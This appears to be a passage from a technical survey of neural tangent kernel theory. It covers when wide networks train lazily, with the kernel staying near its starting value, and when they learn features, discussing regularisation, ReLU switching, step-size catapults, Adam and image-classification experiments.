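*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* proves that real architectures have the same problem. It considers fully connected ReLU networks and a simplified kind of residual network, both under NTK scaling and trained by gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss with two classes. The paper first shows that the infinite-width kernels of both architectures are strictly positive definite, so the kernel matrix on any set of distinct training inputs has a positive smallest eigenvalue λ0. The main theorem states that, at any finite width and from any initial weights, some kernel entry differs at some time from its infinite-width value by at least λ0/(2N²).

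The proof is by contradiction:

- Suppose every entry stays closer than that. Then the smallest eigenvalue of the network's kernel never falls below λ0/2.
- Let u be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the wrong class on each example. The loss then falls at a rate of at least (λ0/2)·‖u‖². Since it cannot fall below zero, u must go to zero, and every training output must grow without limit.
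- Each output is a sum of the last hidden layer's activations times the output weights. For the output to be unbounded, some activation, or the output weight of some active neuron, has to be unbounded too.
- The kernel contains the squares of both. The activations enter through the training of the output weights, and the output weights enter through the training of the last hidden layer's biases. So the kernel is unbounded as well, which contradicts the assumption.

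If no entry of an N × N matrix changes by more than ε, its eigenvalues move by at most Nε. The first step of the paper's proof uses the looser bound N²ε. With the tighter bound, the same proof gives a distance of at least λ0/(2N), which is N times larger than the paper's.

The proof is by contradiction, so it does not give a time at which the kernel leaves its neighbourhood. In the one-weight example that time is exponential in α, which suggests a time exponential in √n for a wide network. The paper also does not prove that the kernel grows to infinity, although its experiments suggest that it does. In one experiment, a four-layer network of width 500 trained for 100,000 epochs to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and the kernel values at three chosen inputs kept growing. A width of 500 corresponds to α ≈ 22, for which the kernel in the one-weight example roughly doubles by t = 70,000,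 so growth within a long run is not surprising at this width.

### Large scale first, or long training first?

Two results from before 2020 seemed to conflict. A large enough initial scale α makes training lazy under cross-entropy over any fixed training time t. But under losses with an exponential tail, the classifier that a homogeneous network eventually approaches does not reflect the linearised model, however large the initial weights are. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) trace the difference to the order in which α and t go to infinity. Training ends at the classifier of the linearised model if α goes to infinity first, but at a different one if t does.

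They worked out where the change happens for diagonal linear networks of depth q, whose output scale is s^q when the initial weights have size s. They trained with the loss e^(−y) and measured progress by the training loss ε instead of by time:

- If log(1/ε) stays much smaller than s^q, training finds the classifier that separates the classes with the smallest Euclidean norm, just as the linearised model does.
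- Once log(1/ε) is comparable to s^q, the solution starts to drift away.
- If log(1/ε) is much larger than s^q, it reaches the separating classifier with the smallest sum of absolute values, provided the examples closest to the boundary stay the same throughout.

The one-weight example fits this picture, since the gap there reaches log 2 when the loss is about e^(−α/2).

In a simulation by Moroshko and colleagues with three training points, two layers and s = 100, the network had only just left the lazy solution when the loss reached 10^(−8700). Even with s = 1, it did not get close to the final classifier until the loss was about 10^(−434), which is below the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. They reached these losses by dividing each gradient by the loss. They also found that at ordinary scales and accuracies the solution resembled neither the lazy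 solution nor the final classifier, so a network that has not reached the final classifier need not be lazy.

### Penalising the distance from the start

One way to keep the outputs finite is to add the penalty ½β‖w − w0‖², which, as noted for convex losses, keeps the error of a wide network at order (log n)^c/√n for all time. Hu and colleagues used this penalty against noisy labels in 2019, but they assumed that the network stays close to its linear approximation. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does for the square loss. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, by an overlapping team, extends the proof to cross-entropy with one-hot labels.

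The penalty works because it is zero at the start. Training never raises the penalised objective, so ½β‖w − w0‖² can never exceed the initial value R0/α², and

‖w(t) − w0‖ ≤ √(2R0/β)/α for all t.

This is the energy bound for a fixed training time T, with T replaced by 2/β. The loss may still push the outputs towards infinity, but the bound limits how far the weights can move.

The penalty also makes the linearised objective strongly convex in the weights, with constant β. Two gradient flows on this objective approach each other at a rate of at least β. The argument for convex losses over a fixed time used only that they never move apart. With this improvement and the new distance bound, the same steps give, for any non-negative convex loss with a Lipschitz gradient,

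‖αh(w(t)) − αh̄(w̄(t))‖ ≤ (Lip(Dh)·R0/(αβ)) · (1 + √k)² for all t, where k = M‖Dh(w0)‖²/β.

With α = √n, this has the same dependence on width as the published theorem, apart from the logarithm, and does not need a positive σ_min. The published proof instead shows that, in a wide enough network, the penalised objective has curvature of at least β/2 in every direction along the path, so the weights slow down exponentially.

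In the one-weight example with α = 100 and β = 0.01, the linearised output settles at 3.36 and the network's output at 3.40. The bound for this case is 25, which is too large to be useful at this scale. For small β the bound grows as 1/β², so keeping the same guarantee when β is halved requires four times the α, or 16 times the width.

One can also find the end point of the linearised run without training. Setting the velocity of its outputs to zero gives

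β(ȳ − αh(w0)) = −Σ(w0)∇R(ȳ),

a system of equations for the N training outputs (N times the number of classes, if there are more than two). Predictions at new inputs follow from the solution and the kernel.

### Softer labels

The other remedy is label smoothing, which replaces the target probabilities 1 and 0 with, say, 0.9 and 0.1. With two classes, the loss is then smallest at y = log 9 ≈ 2.2, where the network's probability equals 0.9, and it rises without limit on both sides. Since training never raises the loss, the outputs stay in a bounded region where the curvature of the loss stays above a positive constant. The reasoning for strongly convex losses then applies again. In the one-weight example, both runs now end at the same output, so the gap between them grows and then closes, as it does under the square loss.

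However, the guarantee can require a very wide network. The constant that replaces μ in the proof is of order e^(−R0/p), where p is the smallest target probability and R0 is the total initial loss. For a two-class network that starts at zero output, R0 is N·log 2, where N is the number of training examples. With p = 0.1 and only ten examples, the constant is about 10^(−30), and the required width grows as the constant shrinks. The constant is this small because the bound is based on a crude worst case, in which a single example accounts for the entire initial loss.

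### Where the softmax belongs

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* treats the softmax as part of the loss, as one can with any non-linear function applied to a wide network's output. Its bounds therefore apply to the logits.

Adding the same number to every logit of an example leaves the softmax unchanged, so without the penalty the loss has no curvature in that direction. With smoothed labels alone, the theorem therefore covers only the differences between logits. The average logit could still drift from that of the linearised model in proportion to t·(log n)^c/√n. This drift does not affect the probabilities, and fixing one logit at zero prevents it.

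In a test with three classes, the kernel of the logits stayed constant but the kernel of the probabilities did not, much as Liu and colleagues had found. A second test repeated the odd-or-even digit task from the divergence paper, again with a four-layer network. The kernel diverged with one-hot labels. With label smoothing it converged, but to values noticeably different from the initial ones, as one would expect because the theorem requires large widths. With a penalty of β = 0.01, the kernel hardly moved, even in a relatively narrow network.

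### Pulling the weights towards zero

The most common penalty in practice is weight decay, ½λ‖w‖², which pulls the weights towards zero instead of towards their initial values. This penalty starts above zero, and under NTK scaling its starting value grows with the width, so the bound on how far the weights can move no longer holds.

A two-layer ReLU network without biases shows how much this matters. For an input of length 1, the output is y = (1/√n)·Σ b_i·σ(a_i·x), and each term of the sum is at most ½(b_i² + ‖a_i‖²) in size. Therefore

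½λ‖w‖² ≥ λ√n·|y|.

Any weights that give an output of 1 incur a penalty of at least λ√n. Under the square loss with a single target of 1, the output that minimizes the loss plus the penalty is therefore zero once λ√n ≥ 1, which is 10,000 neurons for λ = 0.01. If the penalty is instead on the distance from the initial weights, raising the output by 1 adds a penalty of about ½β/Σ(w0), which does not grow with the width.

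Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, derived the dynamics at infinite width. For a network that is homogeneous of degree q, weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies the kernel by e^(−2(q−1)λt) at time t, and the outputs decay to zero after a time of order 1/λ. They proved the decay to zero for the square loss. The derivation relies on a conjecture about wide networks that Aitken and Gur-Ari had proved for polynomial activations.

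Training can still look lazy before that. Components of the error with eigenvalues well above λ vanish first, at almost the same speed as with a fixed kernel. In an experiment with 100,000 ReLU neurons and λ = 0.002, the network followed the fixed-kernel prediction until it had almost finished fitting the digits, and then its training loss rose again. Late in training, it also departed from the infinite-width theory, because a finite network's outputs need not decay to zero.

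A smaller output scale also prevents the collapse. If we write the network as a mean-field network times α, the penalty for an output y is at least λα|y|, and NTK scaling is the case α = √n. If α is fixed, the penalty doesn't grow with the width. The network then learns features, and *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) finds that training has non-zero end points at infinite width. According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), the trained network is again a kernel predictor, but with the kernel it has at the end of training.

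Random noise can counteract weight decay even when α is large. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2020) studies an infinitely wide two-layer network trained with the square loss, weight decay and Gaussian noise in every gradient step. The strength of the noise is matched to the decay, so that without data the weights would keep their initial Gaussian distribution. Each weight eventually becomes independent of its starting value, but the distribution of all the weights stays within a divergence of order 1/α² from the initial one. The kernel is an average over this distribution, so it also stays close to its initial value. The training loss falls exponentially until it reaches a floor of order λ²/α². For inputs that are not parallel, the theorem requires an α of order N³d, up to logarithms, where d is the input dimension.

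## Do the results carry over to ReLU networks and finite step sizes?

The theorems so far assume that the model is smooth in its weights and that training follows gradient flow. Most networks use ReLU neurons, whose output has a kink at zero, and every real training run takes finite steps. Boix-Adserà and Littwin list both assumptions as limitations of their theorem. Wide ReLU networks still follow their linearisation, but proving this requires counting neurons instead of bounding a second derivative. The results also carry over to finite steps up to a definite size. Above that size, a wide network can still train even though its linearisation diverges.

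### Where smoothness fails

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/√n) · Σ a_j·σ(w_j·x),

where σ is the ReLU function, the output weights a_j are fixed at +1 or −1, and training changes only the input weights w_j. All inputs have length 1. The derivative of f with respect to w_j is a_j·x/√n while w_j·x is positive and zero while it is negative. When w_j·x crosses zero, the neuron switches on or off and the derivative jumps by 1/√n, however little the weights have moved. No finite constant Lip(Dh) covers such a jump.

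This network is exactly linear in its trained weights as long as no neuron switches on or off, so it differs from its linearisation only because of such switches. With random initial weights, no training input lies exactly on a neuron's threshold, so no neuron switches while the weights stay within some small ball around w0. At a fixed width, a large enough output scale α keeps the weights inside this ball, so the theorem for a fixed training time also applies to ReLU networks.

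Even in a wide network, some ReLU neurons will switch on or off during training. If the initial weights are standard normal, the smallest |w_j·x_i| across n neurons and N examples is typically about 1.25/(nN), or 0.00001 for 1,000 neurons and 100 examples. Under NTK scaling, each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√n, which is about 0.03 at that width. A proof therefore has to show that too few neurons switch to matter.

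### Counting the switches

The argument appears to go back to August 2018, when Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, observed that the wider the network, the less likely any given neuron is to switch on any given example within a fixed number of steps. Two months later, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, credited them with the observation and turned it into a bound on the kernel. For the network above, the square loss and standard normal initial weights, the bound works like this:

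- Suppose no neuron's weights move further than R. Then w_j·x changes by at most R, so a neuron can switch on the input x only if |w_j·x| was below R at the start.
- The initial value of w_j·x is a standard normal variable. It lies within R of zero with probability at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.
- The kernel entry for two inputs is their inner product times the share of neurons that are active on both. A neuron can change the entry only by switching on one of the two inputs, so the expected change is at most 1.6R.
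- Each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(N/n)·‖y − y*‖. The error never grows, so over a time T we can take R = T·D·√(N/n), where D is the initial error.

The share of neurons that switch and the change in the kernel are therefore both O(1/√n) for a fixed T. With 100 examples, an initial error of 10, T = 1 and a million neurons, R is 0.1, and we should expect at most 8% of the neurons to switch for any one input.

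The square-loss comparison over a fixed time requires only a bound on the change in the kernel, and Lip(Dh) was used there only to get that bound. The outputs of the ReLU network and its linearisation therefore differ by O(1/√n) over a fixed time, the same power of the width as for smooth networks.

Du and colleagues go further and control the kernel for all time, using the same kind of closed-loop argument as in the smooth case. Let λ0 be the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at infinite width, which is positive if no two inputs are parallel. While the smallest eigenvalue at finite width stays above λ0/2, the error decays exponentially and no neuron moves more than √N·D/(λ0√n). If n is large enough, this movement switches too few ReLUs on or off to lower the eigenvalue to λ0/2. The theorem requires a width of order N^6/(λ0^4·δ^3) for a success probability of 1 − δ. The power of N is two higher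 than in Zhu's bound for smooth activations, mainly because the proof adds up the expected changes in all N² kernel entries.

### Is the rate really as good as in the smooth case?

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* bounds the Taylor error everywhere within a fixed Euclidean distance B of the initial weights. For smooth activations, the error is at most a constant times B²/√n, where n is the width, so reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times the width. For ReLU, the bound is about 2B^(4/3)/n^(1/6), and the same reduction takes a million times the width.

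The slow rate arises when the movement allowed by the distance B is concentrated on neurons near their thresholds. For a given input, about n^(2/3) neurons start within n^(−1/3) of their threshold. Moving only these neurons, each by about n^(−1/3), uses a total distance of order 1 and can push all of them across their thresholds. Each then contributes an error of order n^(−1/3)/√n, and the errors add up to order n^(−1/6) if the neurons' output weights have the same sign. The bound therefore has the right power of n for the worst point in the ball. The same rate leads to the condition that Wenger and colleagues found still failed at 10 million neurons.

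Gradient flow moves every neuron by at most c/√n, for some constant c, so it doesn't concentrate its movement in this way. For any given input, at most about 0.8c·√n neurons then switch between active and inactive. Each contributes an error of at most (1/√n)·(c/√n), so the total is at most about 0.8c²/√n. At the weights that training reaches, a ReLU network's Taylor error therefore shrinks as fast as a smooth network's.

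### Training only the biases

The bias-only network of Chaudhari and Moura isolates the effect of switches, because its kernel depends only on the number of neurons active on both inputs. Each neuron has one threshold per training input, and these thresholds divide the space of biases into a grid of cells. Training follows one least-squares problem within a cell and moves to another when a bias crosses a threshold.

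They proved that over a fixed time at most a constant times √n neurons switch on any training input, with high probability. So the number of switches may grow with width while their share vanishes. They trained on 30 points from a sphere in five dimensions for 3,000 steps:

| Width | Neurons switched per input | Share of all neurons | Relative change in the kernel | Difference from the frozen-kernel prediction on new inputs |
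|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 57 | 5.6% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 4,096 | 117 | 2.9% | 0.77% | 2.1% |
| 16,384 | 231 | 1.4% | 0.28% | 1.5% |

The number of switches grew as n^0.48, close to the bound. The change in the kernel was smaller than the bound allows and fell as n^(−0.75) instead of n^(−0.5). Chaudhari and Moura point out that switches in opposite directions can cancel, and this seems to be enough to explain the exponent. The same error pushes neurons with output weights +1 and −1 in opposite directions, so about as many switch on as off. If the signs are random, √n switches leave a net change of about n^(1/4) neurons, and dividing by n gives n^(−3/4). At the largest width, 231 switches would leave a net change of about 15 neurons out of several thousand active on both inputs, or a few tenths of a percent, which matches the measured change.

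The kernel's change falls as 1/n for smooth activations, so by this estimate ReLU networks approach the limit a little more slowly. The estimate may not apply to other architectures, since Lee and colleagues found a rate closer to 1/n in deeper ReLU networks with all layers trained.

The share of switching neurons is also easy to measure in networks not designed to be lazy. In Li and Liang's experiments with two-layer networks on synthetic data, fewer than 10% of the activations differed from their initial state, but *A Convergence Theory Towards Practical Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a ReLU network in which 20–25% of the activations changed from one epoch to the next, and the share kept rising during training. The counting argument gives no guarantee for such a network.

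### The limit on the step size

Gradient descent with step size η takes discrete steps instead of following the smooth path of gradient flow. Under the square loss, as in the theorem of Lee and colleagues, each step on the linearised model multiplies the error along an eigenvector of Σ(w0) with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. This component shrinks only if ηλ < 2, so the linearised model converges for every starting error only if η < 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. When η is between 1/λ_max and 2/λ_max, the component for λ_max changes sign at every step but still shrinks. When η is above 2/λ_max, it grows exponentially.

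Some proofs need far smaller steps than this. Du and colleagues also prove convergence for gradient descent when η is of order λ0/N². For 100 examples and λ0 = 0.05, that is 0.000005, ignoring constants. In their network, λ_max is at most about N/2, so the linearised model is stable at least up to η = 0.04.

For a fixed number of steps, lazy training survives at any step size. Measure the weight change in units of 1/α by writing v = α(w − w0). One step of gradient descent on F_α then becomes

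v_{k+1} = v_k − η·Dh(w0 + v_k/α)ᵀ ∇R(αh(w0 + v_k/α)).

If h is smooth and h(w0) = 0, replacing h by its linearisation changes the right-hand side by only O(1/α), so the outputs of the two runs differ by O(1/α) after K steps. The constant depends on K. If the step size is above 2/λ_max, the constant grows exponentially with K because the linearised run diverges, so the approximation is accurate only for a while.

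### What the network does above the limit

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, found that the network often does not diverge. They solved a two-layer network with no non-linearity, f = (1/√n)·u·v, where u and v are vectors of n weights each. It has a single training example with target 0 and loss f²/2. Its kernel is the single number λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, and gradient descent obeys, with no approximation,

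f_{k+1} = (1 − ηλ_k + η²f_k²/n) · f_k

λ_{k+1} = λ_k + (ηf_k²/n) · (ηλ_k − 4).

While f is much smaller than √n, the terms with f²/n are negligible, so the kernel stays constant and f follows the linearised model. If ηλ0 is between 2 and 4, f grows by a factor of about ηλ0 − 1 per step until it is of order √n. The kernel then starts to fall, because the last bracket in the second equation is negative. Once ηλ is below 2, f shrinks again and training converges. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. If ηλ0 is above 4, the bracket is positive, so the kernel grows along with f and training diverges.

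The table shows the results of the two equations for n = 10,000, with an initial output of 1, an initial loss of 0.5 and an initial kernel of 2, the typical value for standard normal weights.

| Step size η | ηλ0 | Highest loss | Final kernel | Largest stable kernel, 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 348 | 1.22 | 1.67 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 1,609 | 0.15 | 1.33 |
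| 1.8 | 3.6 | 3,562 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 2.1 | 4.2 | diverges | – | – |

Where a model fits its data, the largest eigenvalue of its kernel equals the largest curvature of the square loss, so a smaller final eigenvalue means a flatter minimum. The linearised model cannot move to a flatter minimum because its kernel is the same everywhere.

Widening the network doesn't remove the effect. At width n, the output takes roughly log √n / log(ηλ0 − 1) steps to reach order √n. For ηλ0 = 3, this is about 7 steps at a width of 10,000 and 10 steps at a width of a million. If the width goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, only the divergence appears, but the catapult also appears if the number of steps grows like log n. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023), the change in behaviour at 2/λ0 gets sharper as the width grows, much like a phase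 transition.

### Beyond the solvable model

The product u·v is quadratic in the weights, and quadratic models are the simplest ones whose kernel can change. Two later papers study them more generally. *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets* (2023) proves that a catapult phase exists for certain quadratic models and for homogeneous networks with one hidden layer. For a range of step sizes above the linear limit, the weight vector gets shorter whenever the loss becomes large, which prevents divergence. *Quadratic models for understanding catapult dynamics of neural networks* (2022) compares quadratic models with a two-layer ReLU network of width 10,000, trained on 20 images. In both, larger steps led to a higher peak in the loss and a larger fall in the kernel. Larger steps do not always make the kernel fall further. In the table above, which is for a single example, the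 kernel ends lowest at an intermediate step size.

For deep networks the evidence is experimental. Lewkowycz and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, using the square loss. At step sizes η below 2/λ0, where λ0 is now the largest eigenvalue of the initial kernel, the kernel's largest eigenvalue stayed constant. Between 2/λ0 and 4/λ0, it fell below 2/η, and the loss rose and came back down in fewer than ten steps. ReLU networks still trained at step sizes up to about 12/λ0, three times the limit in the solvable model. Lewkowycz and colleagues suspect that ReLU provides another way to reduce the curvature, but they did not identify it.

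With a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from step sizes above 2/λ0. This comparison favours large steps, because they get further in the same number of updates. When all runs trained for the same total time η·k (step size times number of steps), the residual network still did best above 2/λ0, but a plain convolutional network did equally well at every step size up to the maximum. Flatness therefore explains at most part of the higher accuracy.

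A network can also become lazy again after the catapult. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 512 digits, a linearisation around the weights at step 10 matched the network's final accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ0, but a linearisation around the initial weights did not. A closed-form solution may therefore describe most of the run, but it needs the kernel from after the catapult, and finding that kernel requires training the network through the catapult.

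Under losses other than the square loss, the curvature also depends on the outputs, so the limit on the step size is not a single number. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) shows a catapult effect for deep linear networks under the logistic and exponential losses. Whether it occurs depends on how the two classes can be separated.

### Random batches, momentum and Adam

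Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The argument with v = α(w − w0) applies unchanged if both runs use the same batches, so for a smooth model and a fixed number of steps, the gap between them is O(1/α). Over longer times, as the results on noisy training showed, the noise can drive the weights away from their start unless it shrinks as the model fits its data.

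For ReLU networks, Li and Liang's theorem covers SGD with the cross-entropy loss. It assumes that each class consists of a few tight clusters, well separated from those of other classes, and that every batch contains fresh examples. The step size is proportional to 1/n because their network has no factor 1/√n in front. The proof shows that, until the network classifies new examples well, the true gradient for most neurons matches the gradient computed with every neuron kept in its initial on-off state. The theorem bounds the error on new data but does not compare the outputs with those of a linearised run. The required width also grows with the desired accuracy. Du and colleagues removed this dependence for full-batch training with the square loss.

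The catapult analysis covers full-batch gradient descent, but the deep-network experiments mostly used SGD. Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the same thresholds for SGD unless noise dominates, which would lower them.

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. On the linearised model, this raises the largest stable step size from 2/λ_max to 2(1 + β)/λ_max, or 3.8/λ_max for the common β = 0.9. Lewkowycz and colleagues expected any catapult to start at a higher step size with momentum, but left the question open.

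None of the theorems discussed so far covers Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This cancels the overall size of the gradient, including the factor 1/α that makes weights move less when α is large. At a fixed step size, each weight therefore moves about as far per step for α = 1,000 as for α = 1, so increasing α does not by itself make training lazy. The scaled outputs also change at each step by an amount proportional to α.

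With Adam, reducing the step size in proportion to 1/α restores lazy training. If one also scales down the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, the update for v and the outputs after a fixed number of steps again differ from those of the linearised model by O(1/α). For a wide two-layer network under NTK scaling, the corresponding step size is of order 1/√n. The weights then move a total distance of order 1, and the second-derivative bound of Liu and colleagues implies that a smooth network stays nearly linear over that distance.

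Even then, the closed-form solution based on Σ(w0) does not describe training with Adam. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by almost exactly the step size, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Doubling the error on every training example leaves this step unchanged, whereas under gradient descent it would double the change in the outputs.

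## Do networks trained in practice behave this way?

Many networks used in practice do not train lazily. The theorems imply that training becomes lazy once α or the width is large enough, but not that networks in ordinary use are near that point. In 2019, two groups tested this by raising α in steps on standard networks and tracking how accuracy and the kernel changed. Both found that convolutional networks classified photographs better when they were not lazy, but they reached different conclusions about networks without convolutions.

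### A task with a known answer

Chizat and colleagues first used a task with a known solution. A teacher network with three ReLU neurons produced targets for points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and a student network with 50 neurons learned from 1,000 of these points. They paired the student's neurons and varied the standard deviation τ of its initial weights. Doubling τ acts like multiplying α by four.

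The student's test loss, averaged over ten runs, rose with τ and then levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. Overtraining was not the cause of the high loss, since even the lowest test loss during a lazy run was high.

The task favours feature learning by design, because only three of 100 directions matter and a lazy student's neurons hardly turn towards them. Real data may not have such a simple hidden structure, so this test shows that feature learning can help a great deal, but not how often it does.

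### Turning up α on an image classifier

For a more realistic test, the same group trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They subtracted the network's initial output and used the square loss divided by α², with α set to powers of ten from 1 to 10^7. Each run lasted 70 epochs, or passes through the training images, which was long enough for accuracy at α = 1 to stop improving. They tried initial learning rates from 0.001 to 1,000 in powers of ten, and a rate of 1 gave the best test accuracy at every α.

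They also recorded how often a ReLU unit was in the same state, on or off, for the same test image before and after training. A rate close to 100% strongly suggests that training was nearly linear. As α grew, accuracy dropped substantially and then plateaued, as expected if the network gradually became lazy.

Widening often improves a network, so they next tested the lazy regime under more favorable conditions. They multiplied the number of channels in each layer by 8 for VGG-11 and by 7 for ResNet-18, a residual network, and trained both with cross-entropy. At α = 10^7, the on-off states agreed 100% of the time.

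| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, linearised (α = 10^7) | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised (α = 10^7) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Linear classifier on hand-designed features | – | 82.3% |
| Linear classifier on random features | – | 84.2% |
| Wide VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, ordinary training | 99.4% | 91.0% |

Chizat and colleagues used the two classifiers on fixed features from earlier work and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult, high-dimensional tasks. They added that although wide networks become lazy in theory, the ones that perform well are far from that limit.

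### Linearity or poor optimisation?

The linearised networks did more than 20 points worse than other linear methods, so linearity alone can't explain the result. They also misclassified about 40% of their training images, even though they had more than enough weights to fit them all.

Chizat and colleagues traced the problem to the tangent kernel, which they computed for VGG-11 on 500 images. The network has ten outputs per image, so the kernel has 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times larger than the rest, which fell roughly as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore several thousand times smaller than the largest, and a lazy run takes several thousand times as long to fit the slowest component as the fastest. Images made of random pixels gave a similar spectrum, so the cause seems to lie in the network rather than the photographs. They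 measured the spectrum at VGG-11's ordinary width. It is likely also the explanation for the widened networks, but they did not check this.

The experiment therefore mixes the effect of linearity with the effect of stopping too early. In the α sweep, the 70 epochs suited α = 1, but the lazy runs may have needed far more. Chizat and colleagues also cite a linearised convolutional network whose architecture avoids the bad conditioning. It reached 77.4% accuracy, 16 points better than their own best linearised network and 12 points worse than the ordinary wide VGG-11. Both effects are probably real, but the architectures differ too much to determine exactly how much each contributes.

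A frozen kernel also slows fitting. Ordinary training starts from much the same kernel but fits 99.9% of the images, presumably because the kernel improves during training. A better optimiser might help the linearised network fit the images, but Chizat and colleagues did not try one.

### Where the lazy regime begins

In their main experiments, Geiger and colleagues avoided underfitting by training each network until it classified every training image correctly by a fixed margin. The networks were fully connected, with three hidden layers and the softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU. Geiger and colleagues randomly split the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, into two groups and trained the networks to tell the groups apart. They trained on 10,000 images, with step sizes small enough to follow gradient flow closely, and tested on 50,000.

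These networks already have the NTK scaling. Geiger and colleagues varied α at several widths, plotted the test error against √n·α and rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. The curves for different widths coincided, so the boundary between the two regimes lies at an α proportional to 1/√n, as expected from the argument about width. The kernel's relative change also depended only on √n·α, and at the boundary the change was about as large as the initial kernel.

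When √n·α was 1,000 or more, the test error matched that of a model with its kernel frozen at initialization. A network with α = 1 would need a million neurons per layer to reach 1,000, although its kernel changes only a little during training at much smaller widths.

On the lazy side of the boundary, the kernel's relative change fell as 1/(√n·α). At fixed α, this is a rate of 1/√n, whereas Lee and colleagues measured a rate closer to 1/n. The two experiments differed in many ways, including training set size, which was 10,000 images in this one and 128 in theirs.

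On the other side of the boundary, the kernel changed much more, by a relative amount proportional to (√n·α)^(−a) with a ≈ 1.3. Geiger and colleagues explain the exponent with a rough argument, which they do not present as a proof:

- The inputs to the neurons change at a speed of order 1/(√n·α). They need a time t1 = √n·α to change by an amount of order 1, and until then training is nearly linear.
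- A lazy run takes a time of order 1. If √n·α is large, training ends long before t1.
- If √n·α is small, the network is still far from fitting its data at t1. By then the terms in its last layer have stopped cancelling, and its output has grown from order 1 to order √n. Multiplied by α, this is still much too small.
- Suppose that from then on the weight changes in every layer grow by a common factor g. With L hidden layers the output grows as g^(L+1), so fitting the targets requires g = (√n·α)^(−1/(L+1)). The gradients grow as g^L and the kernel as g^(2L).

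The kernel's change should therefore follow a power law with a = 2L/(L+1). This formula gives 1.33 for two hidden layers, where the measured value was 1.25, and 1.67 for five, where it was 1.7. The agreement is worse for three hidden layers, where the formula gives 1.5. An exponent of 1.7 means that reducing α tenfold makes the kernel change 50 times as much.

The time t1 was also visible in the loss curves. In the feature-learning regime, the loss took a time proportional to √n·α to halve, and it fell sharply around that time.

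ReLU networks showed a third regime between the other two, in which the kernel's change fell only as α^(−1/2). Geiger and colleagues suggest that the number of times neurons switch on or off during training is proportional to 1/α. If these switches affect the kernel independently, their total effect grows only as the square root of their number, much as in the bias-only network. At still larger α, the neurons stop switching and the change falls as 1/α again.

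### Which regime predicts better?

In both lazy and non-lazy training, networks that start from different random weights end up with slightly different predictions. Geiger and colleagues found that the variance of these predictions falls as 1/n, where n is the width. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks removed most of the variation and lowered the test error, and the error of the average hardly depended on the width. Greater width therefore seems to help mainly by reducing this variation.

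They then compared the regimes on other data and architectures. Each of their image tasks split the classes into two groups and used 10,000 training images. The table also includes the results of Chizat and colleagues.

| Experiment | Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chizat and colleagues | Two layers | Targets from three neurons | Feature learning |
| Chizat and colleagues | VGG-11, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
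| Geiger and colleagues | Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Feature learning |
| Geiger and colleagues | Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear |
| Geiger and colleagues | Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | Handwritten digits, handwritten letters, CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Geiger and colleagues | Fully connected, 3 and 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Lazy |
| Geiger and colleagues | Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | Digits reduced to ten numbers per image | Feature learning, by a small margin |

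For the unclear case, the best results came from a narrow range of intermediate α. When √n·α fell below about 10^(−4), test error rose steeply and the predictions varied widely between runs.

Both groups found that feature learning performs better than lazy training for convolutional networks on photographs. Chizat and colleagues generalised from the teacher–student task and two image classifiers, and expected feature learning to perform better elsewhere too. Geiger and colleagues found that lazy training performed better for fully connected networks on most of the real image datasets they tried. Their evidence is cleaner, because the networks fitted their training data in both regimes. But people don't normally use fully connected networks to classify photographs, so the convolutional results matter more in practice.

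The amount of training data may also affect whether feature learning or lazy training performs better. Geiger and colleagues cite a follow-up study, which some of them co-wrote, of a convolutional network on handwritten digits. Feature learning had the lower error at every training-set size, and its error fell as the size to the power −1/2, compared with −1/3 for lazy training. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 3.2 with feature learning and 2.2 with lazy training. Geiger and colleagues' own experiments with 10,000 images cannot show whether a larger training set would also reverse the result for fully connected networks.

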